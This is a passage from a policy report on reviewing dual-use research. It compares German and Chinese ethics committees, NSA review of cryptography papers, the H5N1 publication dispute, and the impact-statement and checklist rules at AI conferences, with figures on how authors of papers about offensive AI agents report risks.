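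The recommendations led to a national joint committee, which Siegmund now co-chairs, and to local committees at research institutions. The joint committee usually has 12 researchers, who in 2024 included a specialist in machine learning theory. It supplies model statutes and guiding questions, and it surveys and advises the local committees. It is not responsible for individual cases.

By September 2024, Germany had at least 122 local committees or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 institutions. Almost 100 institutions had their own, and the others shared one with other institutions, as 15 Bavarian universities do. Some institutions rely on a single commissioner instead of a committee. Others have expanded the role of an existing ethics committee, but Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that the application forms of such committees still focus mainly on the welfare of research participants.

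### Who brings cases and what the committees can do

Researchers normally submit their own projects to the committee. Under the model statutes, they "should seek advice" before starting a project with significant risks to interests such as life, health, freedom, property or peaceful coexistence. The committee can recommend conditions or advise against the project, but the researcher remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead.

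Funders and state laws impose some requirements. DFG applicants who see a direct risk of serious misuse must describe the risks, the benefits and possible safeguards. If their university's rules require them to consult the local committee, they should attach its opinion. In some calls for international projects on quantum technology and the bioeconomy, the federal research ministry required applicants with risky projects to consult their local committee if they had one. A researcher could therefore lose a grant because of a negative opinion, even though the committee cannot stop the project. The higher education laws of four German states also explicitly require that research ethics committees be involved.

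The joint committee's guiding questions address misuse much more directly than China's six matters do. Local committees consider whether the risk is new or could also arise from work that is already public, which is close to asking about marginal risk. They estimate how likely misuse of the findings is, given the skills and equipment needed, and how much damage it could do. They also consider possible countermeasures and the harm that not doing the research could cause. They then decide whether conditions or changes to the publication would reduce the risk enough, and whether to review the project again when its risks are easier to judge.

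One of the joint committee's examples is almost the same as the Shanghai group's project. Researchers in the example use AI to find flaws in the operating systems of Wi-Fi routers, phones and laptops, and criminals could use the results to attack devices that nobody updates. A German committee working through the guiding questions would have to discuss the release of the code and weights. Some members of the joint committee also tested the questions in a simulated consultation about the drug-design model that generated candidate poisons in 2022.

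The questions are less useful for general methods. The German committees are most concerned with research that someone could misuse *directly* to do significant harm. A cheaper way to train language models would probably not fit that description, because a malicious user would still have to build something harmful with it.

### What the German committees have reviewed

In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, local committees reported at least 124 cases, about one for each of today's committees, and gave outright negative advice in nine of them (7%). The true number of cases is higher because many committees did not respond. In the last survey, covering 2022 and 2023, 72 of 142 contact persons took part, from institutions with 59 of the 122 committees. Eleven committees reported a total of 30 cases.

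Nobody knows how many of these cases concerned AI. The joint committee classifies them by academic subject, and computer science shares a category with mathematics and statistics. Of the 30 cases in 2022 and 2023, seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. The contact persons did not give a subject for the other 15. The two computer science projects may not have involved AI, while some of the biology and engineering projects may have.

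The committees approved at least seven of the 30 projects without conditions and 11 with conditions, and they advised against two entirely. One condition was that researchers working on potentially pandemic pathogens should return to the committee with any risky results before publishing them. In other cases, committees recommended restricted publication or a higher level of laboratory safety than the state authority had required.

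Both rejected projects raised concerns about the people involved. In one, an energy project, the committee objected to what it considered a clear case of arms cooperation. In the other, the Chinese partners were known to work with China's military. These concerns are mostly about research security and military ethics, so the rejections are little evidence of how the committees would handle a dangerous result from a trustworthy group.

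A new National Platform for Research Security may take over some of this work. Germany's science council announced plans for the platform, which is meant to bring scientists together with ministries and security authorities (Wissenschaftsrat, 2025). Its steering committee has since held its first meeting (Wissenschaftsrat, 2026). If researchers can take questions about foreign partners there, the local committees will have more time to consider misuse.

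The case figures stop at the end of 2023, before the recent growth in AI agents. The joint committee has since produced another report, which the DFG announced in *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026).

### Legal compulsion and self-governance compared

Formally, China's system has much wider coverage than Germany's, mainly because it includes companies. Germany's local committees serve research institutions, and very few universities of applied sciences have one. The EU's AI Act does not provide the missing coverage, because it exempts both pre-market research on AI systems and models built solely for scientific research.

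Even where a German committee exists, researchers may not know about it. The contact persons estimated their committee's visibility within the institution at less than 50% on average, and a quarter put it below 30%. A legal duty should make the committees more visible, but it would not make researchers better at recognising risks, and both countries depend on researchers to notice that their own project needs review.

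Neither country's committees are fully independent of the institutions they serve. A Chinese company's committee reviews the company's own products, although it must include outsiders and the company must let it work independently. The expert panels provide an outside check, but the government organises them, and the ministry in charge of AI ethics is also responsible for developing the industry. German committees are independent of the government but not of university management. According to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, the vice-president for research often chairs the local committee. That person also has an interest in the university winning grants. Stanford's panel has a similar weakness because its members review their colleagues, but its advice goes to a separate funder.

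Chinese committees have clearer deadlines than German ones. They should answer within 30 days of accepting an application for an ordinary project, and within about 60 days for a listed project, plus the time needed to prepare the second application. In an emergency, they should generally finish within 72 hours. German committees took between one week and three months. Their members have other jobs, rarely have staff, and sometimes need to study an unfamiliar field before they can advise. A fixed deadline would not give them the expertise they lack, and a Chinese committee facing hundreds of AI projects might meet its deadline by reading them quickly.

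China and Germany differ most in the freedom of research. A Chinese committee can forbid a project, and its criteria include public order. The expert-review list also includes systems that can influence public opinion. According to CSET's summary of an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, one purpose of the reviews is to confirm that AI does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". Researchers could therefore have trouble getting approval for work that is politically unwelcome but poses no security hazard, and the measures provide no appeal to anyone outside the committee.

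In Germany, the constitution protects the freedom of research, and the joint committee deliberately avoids setting "red lines" for everyone. Research institutions can still impose their own restrictions. Many universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian purposes only, and local committees sometimes check projects against these clauses. An AI group that wants to help the army defend its networks could therefore meet more resistance than a group with no military partner that plans to publish a powerful hacking tool, especially if the latter never consults the committee.

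The German questions are better for AI than the Chinese ones, but researchers have to answer them too rarely. A university could require projects that release models or code for attacks to consult the committee, but keep the committee's advice non-binding. Reviewers could then raise concerns about misuse, but neither they nor the government would gain the power to ban a topic.

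## How journals and agencies have reviewed papers in biology and cryptography

A German committee can recommend changes to a paper, but a journal editor can refuse to publish it. Cryptography (the science of making and breaking codes) and biology both tried security review at the publication stage long before AI research did. In the early 1980s, American cryptographers began sending manuscripts to an intelligence agency before publication. In 2003, the editors of leading scientific journals agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because someone could misuse it. Reviewers in both fields objected to very few papers, which could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them.

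### The 1977 letter about export law

Until the 1970s, the most advanced American work on codes was secret and done mainly by the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography. With this method, a bank can publish the key its customers use to encrypt messages, because that key does not help anyone decrypt them. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon devised a practical version called RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number.

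In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work could violate arms export laws, and he called the techniques "modern weapons technologies" (quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine by Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, NSA director Bobby Inman denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

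Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal but prosecution was possible. Two of Hellman's graduate students had planned to present their work, and the lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Rivest, at MIT, stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper until he and his coauthors decided to go ahead.

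The government did not prosecute anyone, and its legal position was weak. In May 1978 a Justice Department memorandum concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that the memorandum did not bind the government, so researchers still could not be sure they were safe from prosecution.

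### Leonard Adleman's grant proposal

The NSA could also raise objections before researchers had any results. In 1977 an officer at the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. The NSF kept the final decision and said it would not accept an objection without reasons.

Even expert reviewers missed the most important proposal. The NSA had approved a funding application from Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewers of a proposal for a general AI training method would have the same trouble, and few of them would know their field as well as the NSA knew cryptography.

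In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest, arguing that publishing the likely results openly would seriously harm national security. The NSF told Adleman that it could not fund the cryptographic part of his work. Inman then telephoned him and offered NSA money. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results, and the dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times*. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography.

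The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on the condition that he tell it immediately about any results that might need classification, then hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his money in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms.

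Adleman's condition specified whom he had to tell and how long he might have to wait, while the AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals left applicants to decide both. Adleman's condition still relied on him to recognise a sensitive result.

### The voluntary review of 1981

Inman first tried to get a law restricting publication, but found no support in Congress or the Carter administration. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

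The group rejected compulsory review because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In early 1981 they recommended a trial in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or follow the advice.

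George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the only member to dissent. The Patent Office had once ordered him not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a fine and two years in prison, but withdrew the order after protests. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real code systems, and that a voluntary review might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that poor encryption in businesses was a greater danger to the country than published papers. A committee advising the NSF agreed with much of this, and called the review unnecessary and likely to damage American research.

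Professional societies did little to enforce the system. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to send their papers to the NSA but did not check whether they had. The American Mathematical Society passed on the NSA's requests without endorsing them.

### How many papers the NSA changed

In the first two years of its reviews, the NSA received 35 papers and suggested minor changes to two of them, according to Landau. Wallerstein gives a total of about 46 papers for 1982 and also reports that the NSA saw security problems in two. Everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. By either count, the agency objected to about one paper in twenty.

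By January 1988, researchers had submitted more than 500 papers to the NSA, Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. The agency no longer gave precise figures for how many papers it had asked researchers to change, saying only that it was "a small number". At least one researcher chose not to publish after a request from the agency.

Observers disagreed about whether the system worked. Pierce judged in 1984 that it had failed because researchers were ignoring it. That judgement seems premature given the 500 submissions. Wallerstein had estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so even allowing for rapid growth, the NSA probably saw a substantial share. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect and did not seem to have discouraged research in the long term. But Banisar found in *Stopping Science*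 (1999) that almost no cryptographers without ties to the NSA still submitted papers. Inman recalled that the review "fell apart" after about a decade because cryptography had acquired so many uses. The procedure may have formally remained in effect after most researchers had stopped using it.

The NSA worried less about the average paper than about a "blockbuster", a radical breakthrough that might slip through. The percentage of papers changed does not measure how well the system guarded against that, because a review could handle 499 harmless papers perfectly and still fail if a researcher decided not to submit a 500th that contained such a breakthrough.

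The NSA's forecasts of harm were not very accurate either. Inman said decades later that people outside governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so it damaged intelligence gathering less than he had feared. He had also changed his mind about the benefits. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet, he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect companies' information. Hellman had made a similar argument in 1977, when he told Stanford's lawyer that inadequate commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. The NSA had the expertise to review these papers, but its own work gave it far more reason to notice the harms than to look for the benefits.

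The system would be hard to copy in AI. Wallerstein thought it was workable because cryptography was unusual in having few papers, one agency that understood the subject because it used it, and only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. AI researchers produce far more papers, and no single agency is the obvious place to send them. The Partnership on AI also points out that a method for making realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, which nobody can patch, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the company that maintains it.

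### NSDD-189 and the choice between openness and classification

While the NSA was reviewing cryptography papers, the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1982 that much technology had reached the Soviets, but universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The administration accepted most of this argument in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

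The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development and other work that companies or governments ordinarily keep to themselves. The products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government is to classify it, which makes unauthorised disclosure of the results a crime. Agencies must consider classification before awarding a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards. They may not restrict unclassified research unless a statute allows it.

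Scientists were pleased with the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive's wording left the administration a loophole.

The exception for statutes is large because it leaves room for export controls and patent secrecy orders. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, who had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Their work was Israeli-funded, so the directive would not have protected it anyway. The order required them to warn every American who had seen the research not to disclose it, although they had spent the previous summer lecturing about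 it in Israel, Europe and the United States. Landau reports that the government withdrew the order within two days after American scientists and a reporter called the NSA. Another publication would have added almost no risk, but the Army's reviewers apparently did not know that the work was already public.

For federally funded research, the directive protected scientists from informal pressure and vague categories such as "sensitive but unclassified". It also removed the options between classification and unrestricted publication, so an official who thought that one page of a paper was dangerous had no general power to restrict only that page. Classification suits university AI research poorly because students from many countries may have worked on the code, and the directive does not apply to research that companies fund themselves.

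### The journal editors' statement of 2003

Biologists came under similar pressure after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. In February 2003 the Journal Editors and Authors Group, made up of editors and scientists, responded with its *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. More than 20 publishers of leading journals supported it, including those of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as a way to head off government regulation.

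The editors acknowledged in the statement that they might occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society. In that case, the paper "should be modified, or not be published". They also committed to publishing papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the results, which conflicts with the first commitment when those same details make the paper harmful.

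In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of up to 25 experts in subjects from molecular biology to national defence. It can examine a manuscript and recommend changes, but its advice is not binding. Wasil and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published a paper even if the board had advised against it.

### The two H5N1 papers

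The board's hardest case came in late 2011. Two research groups had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked the board for advice, and in December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details someone could use to repeat the work.

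Redaction was a middle course that NSDD-189 had not provided for. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 2018 article, explains that the government could not impose redaction unless it invoked export controls. Classifying the papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Voluntary redaction was still possible, but no system existed for sharing the missing details with public health researchers who needed them.

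In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work. In March the board examined revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. It had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for threatening strains in nature, and it worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu.

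*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included. The pause on research continued until early 2013. Wasil and colleagues argue that the board's intervention and the pause gave governments time to write new safety standards, which may have mattered more than any change to the papers.

The board had new information when it reversed its position, so the reversal does not show that it was wrong in December. A third of its members still opposed publishing one of the papers. But redaction could have reduced only the data hazard, because the dispute had already revealed publicly that such a virus was possible. The public argument probably also created an attention hazard, since few people outside virology would otherwise have heard of the work.

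Redaction is easier when the authors want it. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but gave it to colleagues who were working on an antitoxin. Only a few people needed the sequence, and the scientists knew who they were.

### What journals' screening has found

Few journals seem to have been looking for dangerous papers before the H5N1 dispute. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 randomly chosen life sciences journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on dual-use research, reports that only 7.7% of those that replied (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. About nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years.

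Some editors did not understand the question. One had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another appeared to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Most of the journals surveyed did not reply. Those without a policy may have been the least likely to do so, so the true proportion with a policy could be even lower.

Little had changed a decade later. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reported in 2021 that only a minority of life sciences journals had written policies for assessing dual-use risks. It also listed the best-known disputes, over the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, work on two types of bird flu, and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In each case, the editors and their advisers eventually decided to publish.

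Journals have released few figures on how many manuscripts they flagged, changed or refused. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors who had concerns about gain-of-function papers almost always published them in full. They usually asked the authors for more detail about safety and security, and often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

Journals probably refuse papers for security reasons more often than the famous cases suggest, because an editor's quiet refusal may never become a public controversy. The authors may then submit the paper elsewhere without mentioning why it was refused, and a journal with no policy on security risks might publish it.

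### Whether hazards are rare or reviewers miss them

The cryptography figures are the better evidence that dangerous papers are rare. The NSA had expert reviewers and strong reasons to object, yet it found problems in only about one paper in twenty. However, authors chose what to submit, and someone with a dangerous result might have been either less or more likely to consult the agency, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

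The biology figures are much weaker evidence of how rare dangerous papers are. A journal that doesn't look for them will report that it has found none, and more than nine in ten of the journals in Resnik's survey had no written policy. Many life sciences journals publish work on subjects such as nutrition or plant ecology and would seldom find a dangerous manuscript even if they looked carefully. But the editor who had unknowingly handled dual-use papers is direct evidence that some go unnoticed, though one editor's experience can't show how often.

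As with grant reviews, the figures leave out researchers who change their plans before they submit anything. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear that the NSA would control the research.

Editors could check their screening by asking trained reviewers to reread a random sample of papers that had passed without comment, much as the American biology board may audit attestations that declare no risk. Finding almost nothing would support the view that hazards are rare, while finding many papers that deserved discussion would show that the screening was weak. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 article, notes that reviewers of biological research had published little about how they assessed it in practice. Without such records, an outsider cannot tell whether reviewers considered a paper's risks carefully or failed to notice them.

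Severe hazards are probably rare, and journals seem poorly equipped to find the few that exist. Rarity makes screening harder, because an editor who sees one dangerous paper in a career gets almost no practice at recognising one.

### What journal policies cover now

Most written policies rely on someone becoming concerned about a paper. The American Society for Microbiology requires referees to tell its editors if a paper could be misused. *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking papers for dual-use potential in 2009, and in 2010 it told authors that its editors would seek extra expert advice if a manuscript worried them. The American government's 2026 policy only suggests that journals consider a review procedure, and only for risky pathogen research.

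*Nature* and its sister journals also asked authors, on the reporting form they used for life sciences papers in 2024, whether misuse of the work could threaten public health, national security, agriculture or ecosystems. The form then listed experiments of concern, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit, but the list did not mention AI. The general question was broad enough to cover a model that designs toxins, but the examples would not have prompted an author to think of one.

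A form like this would work for some AI research in biology. Researchers who built a model to predict how viruses escape immunity would recognise their subject in the list, even though they had done no experiments. The form would be much less useful for the software group's model, which finds flaws in old programs and does not involve pathogens. The group might never see the form, because it is for life sciences papers, and the journal would then depend on a referee to raise the possibility of a cyberattack.

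## Impact statements and checklists that AI conferences require of authors

Several of the largest AI conferences require authors to address the harm their work could do, whatever its subject and even if no referee has raised the possibility of misuse. Authors know the work best, but they also have the most to lose from an honest answer because they want the paper accepted.

### From the 2018 proposal to the NeurIPS checklist

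In a 2018 post called *It's Time to Do Something*, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers in computer science require researchers to discuss the likely harms of their work. Researchers normally described only the benefits. A conference could adopt the idea by changing its submission rules, without a new law or committee.

In early 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impact, including "possible societal consequences—both positive and negative". Carina Prunkl and colleagues describe the rule in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Authors could write that this did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. Referees checked whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of their statements. It also introduced a separate ethics review for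 papers that referees flagged.

The compulsory section lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the next organisers concluded from an author survey and workshop discussions that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The organisers replaced the section with a checklist, which includes a question on whether the paper discusses potential negative effects on society. Dozens of researchers contributed to the checklist, according to NeurIPS, and some of its wording came from an existing reproducibility checklist.

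In 2020 the impact section did not count towards the page limit, so authors could make it as long as they liked. Since the change in 2021, any discussion of harm in the main text has taken up space that could go to results. NeurIPS added a page that year to make up for this, but authors could use it for other content.

### What the conferences require now

The table gives the current rules of NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL's conferences share a review system, ACL Rolling Review, and authors fill in its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*.

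| Conference | What authors must provide on possible harm | Whether a weak answer can sink the paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A "yes", "no" or "n/a" on whether they discussed "potential negative societal impacts", if appropriate for the paper | "No" and "n/a" are generally not grounds for rejection; a missing checklist means rejection without review |
| ICML 2026 | A statement of the work's "potential broader impact", including ethical aspects and future consequences for society | Possibly, because referees can lower the score for ethical problems the authors have not addressed |
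| ICLR 2027 (papers due September 2026) | Nothing beyond agreeing to a code of ethics; an ethics statement of up to one page is optional | Not for leaving out the statement |
| ACL conferences | A "yes" or "no" on whether they discussed "any potential risks", with a justification for a "no" | A justified "no" is not grounds for rejection; systematically missing sections or justifications mean rejection without review |

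ICML gives referees the most power to penalize a weak impact statement. Its instructions to referees list "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the possible reasons for the lowest score. However, ICML also gives authors a stock statement to copy, which says that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns that the use of this statement will be obvious if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. An author who overlooks a hazard, or prefers not to mention it, can therefore use the stock statement safely as long as no referee notices the hazard.

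NeurIPS and ICML both tell referees to reward authors for being open about potential harm. The instruction is sensible, but an author deciding how much to admit can't know whether the referees will follow it.

Researchers who develop general methods have little to do under these rules. NeurIPS expects authors to point out a "direct path to any negative applications". Someone who improves an image generator might mention disinformation, but someone who develops a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train such generators faster. ICML's *Research Ethics* similarly says that authors need not cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method. The invented group with the cheaper training method could therefore answer "n/a" in good faith. The exemption is reasonable, since most of these authors could only guess, but it leaves out research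 that could affect far more people than a single application.

The software group's model could be used directly for cyberattacks, so the group would have to discuss them or justify leaving them out. It would also have to answer a NeurIPS question about safeguards, such as access restrictions, for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS wants results to be reproducible but accepts limited access to a model as one way to achieve this, so the rules would allow the group to keep the weights private.

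ICLR now requires authors to include a statement on their use of AI tools, but an ethics statement remains optional. Its guidelines suggest that authors write one if their paper raises concerns such as "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". Like an attestation in biology, an optional statement depends on authors recognising the hazard.

NeurIPS publishes the completed checklists with accepted papers. The ACL's conferences have done so since 2025, as announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can therefore compare an author's answers with the paper, which is useful because referees have little time to do it.

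### What authors wrote in 2020

The best evidence on how authors respond comes from the one year in which NeurIPS required an impact statement in a separate section. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

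To find out how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement, the researchers read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer. They counted 185 as opting out, or 10% of all papers, though this took some judgement because 74 of the short statements were ambiguous. The opt-out rate was 25% for papers on theory and 24% for those on optimisation, compared with 2% for applications and 1% for the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had told theorists they didn't have to write a statement, but three-quarters of them did.

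Employers made less difference, with authors opting out in 11% of purely academic papers, 7% of purely industrial ones and 9% of those with both kinds of author. The industrial figure is based on only eight opt-outs. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in those whose authors all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may explain the difference, but so may the effort of writing in English.

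Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as those of "limitation" (1.3 against 0.6). The researchers acknowledge that counting words is a crude method. An author who writes that a system could help doctors describes a benefit without using any of the listed words, so the true imbalance may be larger.

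*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, by Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, groups the consequences that authors named in a sample of 300 impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues give the main percentages: bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and effects on workers in 6%. Some authors mentioned no negative consequences or stated that there were none.

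This study does not list deliberate misuse as a separate type of impact, though it could come up under others, such as effects on the media. The word "malicious" appeared only 113 times in the full set of statements, so at most 6% of the papers used it. Some authors will have described attackers in other words, but these figures suggest that the statements were better at drawing out harms the field already discussed, such as bias, than security hazards.

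Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed NeurIPS authors about their impact statements. According to a summary by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help. Some who supported the requirement thought its most valuable part was the thinking it prompted.

This evidence is limited because the collected statements come only from accepted papers and date from a year when authors had almost no examples to follow. Length is also a poor measure of quality, since one sentence naming a serious misuse is more useful than a page about the environment. Nobody appears to have studied the checklist that replaced the statements as thoroughly. Ashurst and colleagues expected the checklist to be harder to monitor, because authors can now discuss harm anywhere in the paper.

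### Papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks

The clearest evidence that naming a harm does not reduce it comes from research on AI agents that attack computer systems, usually to help the owners find weaknesses before criminals do. The hazard in such work is hard to miss. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced such an agent. They scored each paper on 11 points, drawn from an established report on the ethics of computing research and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. One researcher scored all the papers, two language models scored them separately, and both researchers then settled the disagreements.

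Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) recognised that the work was dual-use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. They counted three kinds of measure as concrete: reporting a newly found weakness to the company responsible, restricting access to the tool for safety reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to about a third. 91% of the papers described precautions that kept the agent from causing damage during the experiments.

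Only 23% of the papers that mentioned dual use reported a concrete countermeasure. The figure for the other papers was 4%, but with so few papers, this difference could easily be due to chance. Papers that mentioned dual use were clearly more likely to give at least general advice to defenders (52% against 9%).

Half of the papers released their code or the prompts that drove the agent. These papers mentioned dual use more often than the others (70% versus 44%). Perhaps researchers who plan to release a tool feel more need to discuss its risks. Some may also treat the discussion as a substitute for restricting access. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

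The figures cover only what researchers reported, and some may have done more. For example, 43% of the papers did not mention whether the code was available, and some of those groups may have withheld it because of the risk. If all of them did, and general advice also counts as a countermeasure, the gap would be much smaller, but still only 70% of the papers would have one.

Peer review did not seem to make discussion of ethics more common. Papers that Happe and Cito found only as preprints were about one and a half times as likely to discuss ethics as published ones, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the study cannot show whether those rules work.

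### The case for statements

Prunkl and colleagues set out the arguments for and against impact statements in February 2021. In favor, they argue that researchers understand their own methods and the limits of those methods, so they may anticipate a harmful use or a dangerous failure before anyone else does. This gives regulators and other researchers more time to respond. Researchers who have to reflect on harm for every paper might also make a habit of it and eventually choose different projects. Finally, the published statements record which risks AI researchers agree about and which they dispute.

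The argument about the public record has the most support. Anyone can read the 2020 statements, and two research teams have used them to learn which harms authors consider or neglect. There is less evidence that writing a statement makes authors reflect, though some reported that it did. The argument about habit matters most, because a statement written for a finished paper comes too late to change that project and can only influence later ones. No study appears to have followed researchers over several years to see whether writing statements changes their later projects.

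### The case against, and some replies

Critics complain most often that the statements are boilerplate. The statements' short average length and the little time authors spent on them support this. Ashurst and colleagues reply that it is unfair to judge the idea by its first year, when authors had little warning, guidance or incentive. That was a good reply in 2021, but it is less convincing now that ICML gives authors boilerplate to use. A defender could say that the stock statement spares authors with nothing to report from inventing something, and makes substantial statements easier to find. This would be true if authors used it only after considering the question and finding nothing to report.

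Another objection to impact statements is that AI researchers lack the expertise to write them. Prunkl and colleagues point out that nobody would expect an ethicist to write a section on whether a definition of fairness is computationally feasible. Asking computer scientists to predict effects on society might suggest that the task is easy, and a confident but shallow statement could give readers a false sense of security. The objection is strong for effects on employment or inequality but weaker for security hazards, because the researchers who built a model probably know more about how criminals could use it than any ethicist does.

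Jessica Hullman, who worked with Nanayakkara on studies of the 2020 statements, suggests a way around the lack of expertise. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* proposes that authors cite existing critical research when they discuss related work. Authors already know how to do this, and they often write that section early. A reader replied in the comments that authors would grab any citation at the deadline and copy it from paper to paper, whatever its quality. The idea seems useful for a known problem such as bias in face recognition, but it would do little for a new hazard because the critical research would not exist yet.

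Weak incentives are probably the most serious problem. Authors under deadline pressure gain more from another experiment than from a better statement. Prunkl and colleagues add that authors may discuss minor risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's, and that companies may fear legal trouble if their staff describe serious ones. In 2020, 39% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one author who worked in industry. The opt-out rate for these papers was similar to that for other papers, but this does not show that their statements covered the serious risks, because someone can write a long statement that leaves out the worst one.

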